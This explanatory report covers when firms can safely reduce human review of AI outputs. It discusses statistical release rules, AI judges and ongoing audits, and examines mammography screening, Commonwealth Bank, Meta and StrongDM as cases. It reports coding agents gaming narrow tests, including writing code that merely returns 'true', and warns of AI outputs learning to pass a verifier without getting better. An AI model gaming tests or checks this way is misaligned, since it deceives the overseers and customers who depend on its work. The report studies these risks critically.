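Cho and Sun's main case study used 8,495 questions about financial reports, some of which required combining figures from several tables. GPT-5.4-mini generated the answers, and GPT-6 Luna, a stronger OpenAI model, verified them. The tolerance was 5% and δ was 10%. The researchers used 7,495 questions to choose a rule and the other 1,000 to test it. They repeated the choice 30 times for each number of evaluations.

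| Expert evaluations | Average share of tasks automated | Released error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The average rose from 2.50% to 24.17% mostly because the additional evaluations made it more likely that a firm could prove one particular rule was safe. Each figure is an average over 30 repetitions. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved the rule in only 3 repetitions and left everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29. The rule required a perfect score within ten attempts, and it always automated 25% of the test questions.

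This also explains why the error rate hardly changed. The rule released 250 of the 1,000 test answers, and 3 of them were wrong. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.5%.

Even with 5,000 evaluations, experts still had to handle three quarters of the tasks. If evaluating an answer takes as long as handling a task, the firm recovers the time only after about 20,000 tasks. The evaluations add much less work if staff already review every output and only have to record their verdicts.

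The study needed thousands of evaluations partly because it tested three thresholds at once. The two lower thresholds passed far more answers, so only about one evaluation in eight applied to the threshold that the method approved. A firm could instead use a small pilot to find a promising threshold, then test only that one on new tasks.

The number of evaluations needed also depends on the AI's true error rate, and is smaller the further that rate is below the tolerance. In one of Cho and Sun's simulations, with a tolerance of 10%, the method needed 600 evaluations to be reasonably sure of automating 90% of tasks when the error rate was 5 percentage points below the tolerance. When the gap was 1 point, it needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that, with any method, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the evaluations needed.

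The researchers compared their method with relying on the verifier alone. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of tasks, with a released error rate of 5.7%. They count this as a violation of the 5% tolerance, although the excess is small enough to be chance. A looser version had a released error rate of 8.2%, which is clearly above the tolerance. Requiring three perfect scores in a row released no errors but automated only 1.3% of tasks.

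The judgements came from the benchmark's answers and an automated grader, which the researchers checked against the financial reports. No working experts took part. The researchers also dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine. A firm would still have to deal with its ambiguous cases, and its experts might disagree about them.

### Sending uncertain cases upwards

A firm can use a cascade instead of having a verifier check every answer. A small, cheap model answers first. Tasks on which it has low confidence go to a larger model, and if that model's confidence is also low, they go to a person. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built such a system from small Llama models. They asked a model whether each answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence,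 and used 100 questions with known answers to make that probability more realistic. In most of their tests, the cascade was more accurate and cheaper than a single model.

The conversion matters because language models' stated confidence tends to be too high, as *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) points out. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 85% of the time, a firm that releases them all will be wrong three times as often as it expects. The best signal of confidence also depends on the task. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) cites evidence that agreement among repeated answers is less useful for short factual questions, where the probabilities a model assigns to its own words work better.

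*RouteNLP* (2026) sets its thresholds using 500 examples for each task and model. Its statistical guarantee applies to the average over all requests, not to each one, and fails if the mix of requests changes. *RouteNLP* therefore recommends using these thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system once it is in use.

A larger model helps only if it is right where the smaller one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with AI graders, using a cheap one called Jev as the first stage and language models that cost at least 16 times as much as the second. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The two-stage systems saved money, but they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than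 the best single grader, even when the thresholds for using the second stage were chosen in hindsight.

A cascade can still be a sensible way to save money. Its confidence threshold is a release rule, so the firm can test it like any other, by having experts check 59 or more of the outputs it would release.

### Replacing the experts with an AI judge

Expert evaluations are the expensive part of all these tests, so a firm may want an AI to do them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had 208 people each write captions for 20 images. Grading the captions cost $11.67 with GPT-4o and $6,480 with three graduate students.

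People who knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions wrote longer ones in less time, and the quality was 12–20% of a standard deviation lower than that of equally long captions written for a human judge. The November 2024 experiment studied people's work, so it doesn't show how an AI generator would respond. But a firm that uses an AI judge to grade its staff's corrections could see a similar drop in quality.

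*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid experts on a harder task, evaluating 45 research papers in economics and social science. The rank correlation between two experts' overall ratings was 0.43. The correlation between GPT-5 Pro and an individual expert was about 0.44, after correcting for the study's use of the experts' average rating. GPT-5 Pro cost several dollars per paper, far less than an expert. It rated papers an average of 6.4 points out of 100 higher than the experts did, and it missed some of their main criticisms.

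This is good evidence that GPT-5 Pro could serve as an additional reviewer, but weaker evidence that it judges papers correctly. It agreed with the experts only as well as they agreed with one another, and they often disagreed. Rank correlation also does not measure bias. A judge that added 6.4 points to every expert rating would correlate perfectly with the experts but let more papers past a fixed pass mark.

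Even a high rate of agreement is a poor guide to how many bad outputs get through. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people on 88.3% of legal answers, and almost all its mistakes were rejections of answers that people considered correct. The table compares it with an imaginary judge that agrees equally often but makes the opposite mistakes.

| Per 100 answers | Actual judge | Imaginary judge |
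| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers accepted | 61.2 | 71.1 |
| Good answers rejected | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Bad answers rejected | 27.1 | 17.2 |
| Bad answers accepted | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Released error rate | 1.4% | 13.2% |

A firm should measure an AI judge's catch rate and false rejection rate separately, using the kind of output it will judge in practice. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, one AI judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on answers written by people, but failed the same test on answers written by AI, where its grades were compared with a single expert's.

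Adding more AI judges doesn't help as much as one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With n judges and an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

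n / [1 + (n−1)r]

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 give about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. If all three approve a letter, the insurer learns only a little more than it would from one approval.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes keeping human ratings for a random subsample and using the AI's ratings to make the estimate more precise. The human ratings correct any bias in the AI's. If the AI's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, a firm can use 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings to get an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings alone would give. The firm would still need at least 60 human ratings however many AI ratings it added, because the AI's ratings don't explain the remaining 30% of the variation.

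A weaker judge can replace few human ratings. GPT-5 Pro's scores for research papers had an ordinary correlation of 0.34 with the experts' average, so they explained about 12% of the variation and could replace at most about 12% of the human ratings. Kim's method also estimates an average, so a firm can use it to track an error rate but not to decide whether a particular letter is safe to send.

### When a passed test stops being evidence

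Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes that the generator, the verifier and the kind of task stay the same. If the vendor updates the model, the old evaluations describe the previous version. The tasks can also change. An insurer that tested its AI in a quiet summer might receive thousands of flood claims in the autumn.

The guarantee also assumes that the experts are right. If they catch only 70% of bad letters, an error rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and the insurer needs 85 apparently clean letters instead of 59. If they catch 40%, as people shown AI explanations did in Irons and colleagues' experiment, the insurer needs 149. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a similar correction for AI judges into its estimate of the error rate. The insurer has to know roughly how often its judges miss errors, which it can measure by planting some.

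A sample is less informative when errors tend to occur together. Suppose the insurer checks 60 letters, six from each of ten templates, and the correlation between errors within a template is 0.5. By the formula for AI judges, six letters from one template are worth about 1.7 independent ones, so the whole sample is worth about 17. Finding no errors in 17 independent letters rules out only error rates above about 16%. The insurer would learn more from 60 letters that each used a different template, if it had that many templates.

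An acceptable overall error rate can hide a group of outputs that are often wrong. Suppose 95% of letters are routine and 1% of those are bad, while 20% of the letters about unusual claims are bad. The overall error rate is just under 2%, so the AI could pass a test with a 5% tolerance and still mislead one in five customers with unusual claims. The insurer should test such groups separately or keep reviewing them.

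Very costly errors are even harder to rule out. To show that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 letters, the insurer would need to check about 30,000 letters and find no such error. Few firms can have experts check that many, which is another reason to have a specialist read every letter that confirms a very large claim. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on whether a reviewer could fix the error, as well as on the factors in the cost rule.

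### The checks that must continue

Because any of these conditions can change after approval, the insurer has to keep sampling, however well the AI did in its original test. Suppose it sends 1,000 letters a week without review, has an expert check a random 50 of them, and restores full review if the expert finds three or more bad letters in a week. While 1% of letters are bad, this rule causes a false alarm about once every 72 weeks. If the rate jumps to 5%, the rule triggers an alarm in 46% of weeks, so the insurer will take about two weeks on average to notice and will have sent roughly 110 bad letters by then. A larger sample would shorten the delay.

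The sample has to be random and include letters with high confidence scores. If experts see only the letters that the AI marks as doubtful, nobody will discover that it has started giving high scores to letters with errors.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust the amount of review automatically. A person checks every output below a confidence threshold and a random fraction of those above it, and corrects any errors. When a spot check finds an error above the threshold, the threshold rises, so people review more. When a reviewer finds an error below it, the threshold falls slightly. If people spot-check 5% of outputs above the threshold and the target is to let 20% of the AI's errors through, an error found in a spot check moves the threshold 75 times as far as one found below it. This is partly because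 each error found in a 5% sample stands for about 20 that occurred.

This method makes no assumptions about how the AI or its tasks change over time, so it avoids one of the main weaknesses of a single test before release. But it controls the share of the AI's errors that escape review, not the released error rate. If a fifth of errors escape, 2% of all outputs go out wrong when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and this rises to 6% if the AI gets worse and is wrong 30% of the time. The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. With 5% spot checks and a typical step size of 0.05, the method guarantees that the share that escapes is within 10 percentage points of the target only after about 400 AI errors. An AI that is right 98% of the time would take about 20,000 outputs to make that many. Like Cho and Sun, Gibbs and colleagues also assume reviewers are always right.

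The insurer can also watch for warning signs that take no expert time to spot. A sudden rise in the share of letters that pass the verifier could mean that the AI has improved, or that it has learned to get letters past the verifier without making them better. More complaints or an unfamiliar type of claim would also be a reason to sample more letters. A single severe error should bring back review for that kind of letter, because waiting for a statistically significant number would let too many more go out.

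After a model update, the insurer should review every letter until the new version has passed its own test. Checking the 181 letters in the test at four minutes each takes an expert about 12 hours, not counting the other letters that need review in the meantime. The insurer should also ask the vendor to announce updates or let it stay on a fixed version, since it can't retest a model if it doesn't know the model has changed. It also needs to run a new test after any change to the verifier, the instructions or the help articles that the AI draws on.

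## What happened where human review was reduced?

Before cutting human review, few organisations collected the kind of evidence the insurer would need. The documented cases range from a randomised trial in breast screening to a software team that banned code review on its first day.

| | People's job before | What changed | Evidence beforehand | Measured afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
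| Breast screening in Sweden | Two radiologists read each scan | One radiologist read most scans | Earlier studies, then a safety check during the trial | Cancers found at screening and in the next two years |
| Commonwealth Bank's phone line | Staff answered calls | A voice bot took some calls, and the bank announced 45 job cuts | A claimed fall in calls | Number of calls, disputed |
| Meta's code | Colleagues reviewed changes | Software approves low-risk changes | Risk scores and safety records | Reverts and incidents |
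| Meta's product risks | Staff assessed new features | AI was to assess up to 90% | None reported | None reported |
| StrongDM's code | None, as the team was new | Nobody reads the code | A hunch and early experiments | No defect rates reported |

In every case, the organisation that provides the service still answers for mistakes.

### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes, one radiologist read the scans scoring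 1–9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

In an early analysis, AI-supported mammography screening cut the number of readings by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Giving every scan a single reader would have cut readings by about half, so the great majority of women in the AI group had only one reader.

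The researchers checked safety before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for double reading. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was good evidence that detection hadn't dropped. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

A single reader might still miss cancers that a second would have caught. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

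| | AI support | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meant to show that the new method isn't much worse than the old one. The researchers had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support narrowly passed.

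The trial didn't establish a reduction in interval cancers, although the Lancet's press release, which ecancer reproduces, presents the result as a 12% reduction. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, and the data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 32 interval cancers per 100,000 women. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but that could be chance too.

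The rise in cancers found at screening is more convincing, though its benefit to patients is less certain. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Overall, 420 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 355 in the other group. Since the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have had a similar number of cancers. Some of the extra 65 may be cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening. Others may never have caused any harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Chance could also explain part of the gap.

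In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, an expert panel sees the detection of the additional cancers as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening will provide a better test. If AI support finds cancers earlier, radiologists should then find fewer new ones among the same women.

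### Why the trial doesn't justify removing every radiologist

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial has no data on what happens to women whose scans are read only by a machine. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals, because the method still requires at least one radiologist.

The risk scores give some idea of how many cancers could be missed without human review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in MASAI on Norwegian screening data. It gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the software had cleared every scan with a lower score without human review, women with the other 12.9% would have been wrongly told they were clear. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which would halve the number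 missed. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. The software and the radiologists therefore each detect cancers that the other misses, which is a good reason to use both.

A programme could instead let the software clear only the scans with the very lowest scores. That might be safe, but it would need its own trial, in which nobody reads those scans.

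It also matters how many reviewers there were to begin with. Swedish screening went from two readers to one for most scans. The homeware shop has only one employee checking each reply, so removing her would leave no human check. A manager who cited MASAI to justify removing her would be relying on a result about a different change.

The trial also took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Less experienced radiologists may rely on the software more. Because the AI both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each function contributed.

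Screening programmes have practical reasons to adopt the method anyway. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points to a shortage of radiologists and to new guidelines that extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies that also found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI support, and it expects AI-supported reading to be part of screening in future. England has been more cautious. In February 2025, the British government announced its own trial with nearly 700,000 women. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, recommends continuous monitoring wherever programmes introduce AI, since its effects may differ between regions and over time. The gap between two versions of the same software supports her advice.

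### Job cuts and a reversal at Commonwealth Bank

The staff at Commonwealth Bank of Australia answered customers' calls and weren't checking an AI's work. The bank wanted a voice bot to take over part of their job.

In July 2025, the bank told its staff union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that the bot would replace, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But the Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

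Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would have had 1,000 more to answer. The bank had to base its staffing on a forecast of the calls that would still reach staff, which depended on how many calls customers made as well as how many the bot handled.

In August, the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts and apologised to the employees, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. It told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*) that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations". According to the Finance Sector Union, managers conceded that they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

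Neither account includes weekly call figures or the share of callers who got a wrong answer from the bot. The case is good evidence that the bank misjudged how many staff it needed, but it isn't evidence that the bot made more mistakes than people did.

It also doesn't show that the bank gave up on the idea. In May 2026, its chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. Later that year, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that hundreds of people had lost jobs supporting the bank's online chat. They worked for a contractor based in Johannesburg, so the Australian union probably had less power to challenge the decision.

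A CBA manager said that about 84.6% of the bank's self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel", according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Information Age broadened this to say that a chatbot resolved almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee's help. The manager's figure covers only self-service messaging, and the system sends some sensitive conversations to staff. "Resolved" may also include customers who accepted a wrong answer or gave up. The bank could find out by having staff check a random sample of resolved conversations and by counting how many customers came back with the same problem.

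### Code and product risks at Meta

Meta has reduced human review of both its code and the risks of its new products. It has published much more about the code. Its system, called RADAR, approves some changes without a person, and those changes caused fewer reverts and incidents than others. The rules for what RADAR may approve depend on where a change comes from. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that ranks changes by how likely they are to cause trouble:

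| Source of the change | Share that may qualify by default |
| --- | --- |
| Written by a person | Safest 5% |
| Written by AI from instructions not yet on an approved list | Safest 20% |
| Written by AI from approved instructions with a strong safety record | Safest 50% |

Parts of Meta can set their own limits. A change must also pass other checks, and RADAR may not approve changes to open-source code or to code covered by US financial reporting law. After RADAR approves an AI-written change, a person has a set period to reject it before release. If a person wrote the change, the first stage of approval only postpones human review until after release. A second, stricter stage can remove the need for that review.

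The risk score alone could account for much of the gap in incidents. In an example from the paper, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that later cause an incident. A change in that group is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it, even if people review both the same way.

Meta later relaxed one limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. The paper gives a single comparison of revert rates for all of RADAR's changes, so readers can't tell whether the newly eligible ones were riskier. (It also puts the reduction in the time taken to close a change at "over 330%", which is impossible. The 35% reduction in review time is easier to interpret.)

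Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is somewhat surprising, because people who know how a change went wrong tend to think the fault was easy to spot. But the experts worked for the company that had removed the review, and outsiders can't check their reasoning.

Meta's other change involves judgement more than verification. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, staff had considered whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI, with a list of conditions to meet before launch.

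Meta's aim was to make decisions faster. It said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Former employees told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk, and that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

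NPR's report gave no error rates for the staff or the AI. A bad assessment is harder to detect and undo than bad code. Engineers can revert a faulty change within minutes, but a company can't take back personal data once it has leaked, and harm to teenagers might take years to show up in statistics. Under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Meta must assess the privacy risks of new products, so it must answer to the regulator for a poor assessment even if an AI made it.

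### StrongDM's ban on human code review

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can access a company's systems. Justin McCarthy, its chief technology officer, started a three-person AI team in July 2025. McCarthy (2026) lists two of the team's rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people must not write code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

McCarthy says the approach began as a hunch. He had noticed in late 2024 that AI agents working on long programming tasks had started to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors. The agents still cheated, however, and when given a narrow test, they might write a program that only returned "true", which passed the test but did nothing useful.

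The team responded by writing scenarios that describe what a customer would do with the software from start to finish. It often keeps these scenarios outside the code base so that the agents can't tailor the code to them. Another AI then estimates how often the software would satisfy a user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, where a mistake harms nobody.

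The people on the team have therefore moved from reading code to deciding what the software should do and how to test it. But McCarthy doesn't report how many defects or security flaws reached customers, and because the team never had human review, there is no earlier period to compare it with.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a software developer from outside the team, describes visiting it in October 2025 and being impressed by the imitation services. He compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team to test a product aggressively, which is expensive but works well. But he calls security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He also questions the cost, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, or about $20,000 a month. A firm could hire another engineer for that,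 although one engineer couldn't read everything the agents write.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so the AI judge may overlook the same faults as the agents, however many scenarios it runs. Hiding the scenarios from the agents makes cheating harder but doesn't solve this problem.

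A customer with a contract can make a claim against the company that sold the software, whoever or whatever wrote it, so the article's claim that nobody knows who is liable when unreviewed code fails seems too strong. The main difficulty is proving or disproving that the company took reasonable care. StrongDM could show its test scores, but as Stanford Law School points out, no industry standard defines a good enough score. Software companies still use the same broad disclaimers they used when engineers read every line, so customers may bear more of the risk without having agreed to a different product.

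HumanLayer tried the same approach and abandoned it. In the conference talk *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, Horthy (2026) says his company stopped reading its code in July 2025. Eventually the agents ran into a problem they couldn't solve, and while the site was down, the engineers had to find the fault in code they had stopped reading three months earlier.

Horthy blames the way companies train coding models. A model gets a reward when its code passes the tests, but bad design often causes no trouble until months later, when changes in one place start to break things elsewhere. HumanLayer has brought back code review. For larger tasks, people now also agree on the purpose, the architecture and the detailed design before an agent writes anything, which leaves less to argue about in the finished code.

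This account comes from one company and includes no figures, and Horthy sells tools and advice to firms that use coding agents. Models have also improved since 2025. He thinks they are still poor at keeping code easy to maintain, but admits he can't prove it because no good benchmark exists.

Newman and colleagues report that OWASP, which publishes security guidance, and Debian, which develops a free operating system, require human review of all proposed changes. But they name OpenAI, alongside StrongDM, as a company whose agents develop software with little or no human involvement. One of OpenAI's engineers, Ryan Lopopolo, wrote in February 2026 that people on his team could review changes but didn't have to. At first, the team had spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up poor AI-written code. A count of finished changes would not include that time. OpenAI sells coding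 agents, so it has a commercial interest in how well this approach works.

Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). McCarthy's account is from a month earlier, so it describes the practice of a small team rather than that of the merged company.

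### What the better results have in common

The Swedish trial and Meta's code review have the best measured results. Both used a risk score to decide which cases needed less human review, rather than cutting it equally everywhere. Both could stop early, because the trial's researchers checked safety partway through and Meta can pause automatic approval for a source of changes that has caused an incident. They also counted harm that appeared after review, such as interval cancers and failures in the live product. Commonwealth Bank seems to have judged its bot by how much work it took over, but a bot can take over work while giving bad answers.

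Two cases are too few to show that these features caused the good results. The comparison is also partly circular, because an organisation that doesn't count errors can't demonstrate a good outcome. StrongDM's customers can't tell from test scores alone how good its software is.

The public record also depends on who has a reason to report results. The MASAI researchers registered their trial and defined its main outcome in a protocol, so they could hardly have left out the interval cancers if the number had risen. Companies have no such obligation. Meta and StrongDM chose to describe systems they are proud of, and Horthy described a failure that supports the case for what his company sells. Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public because a union challenged it.

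Information Age lists Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and IBM among firms that rehired staff after replacing people with AI. Counting news stories won't show what share of cuts to human review went wrong, because a firm has little reason to announce that it brought back a few reviewers and may not mention cuts that caused no trouble.
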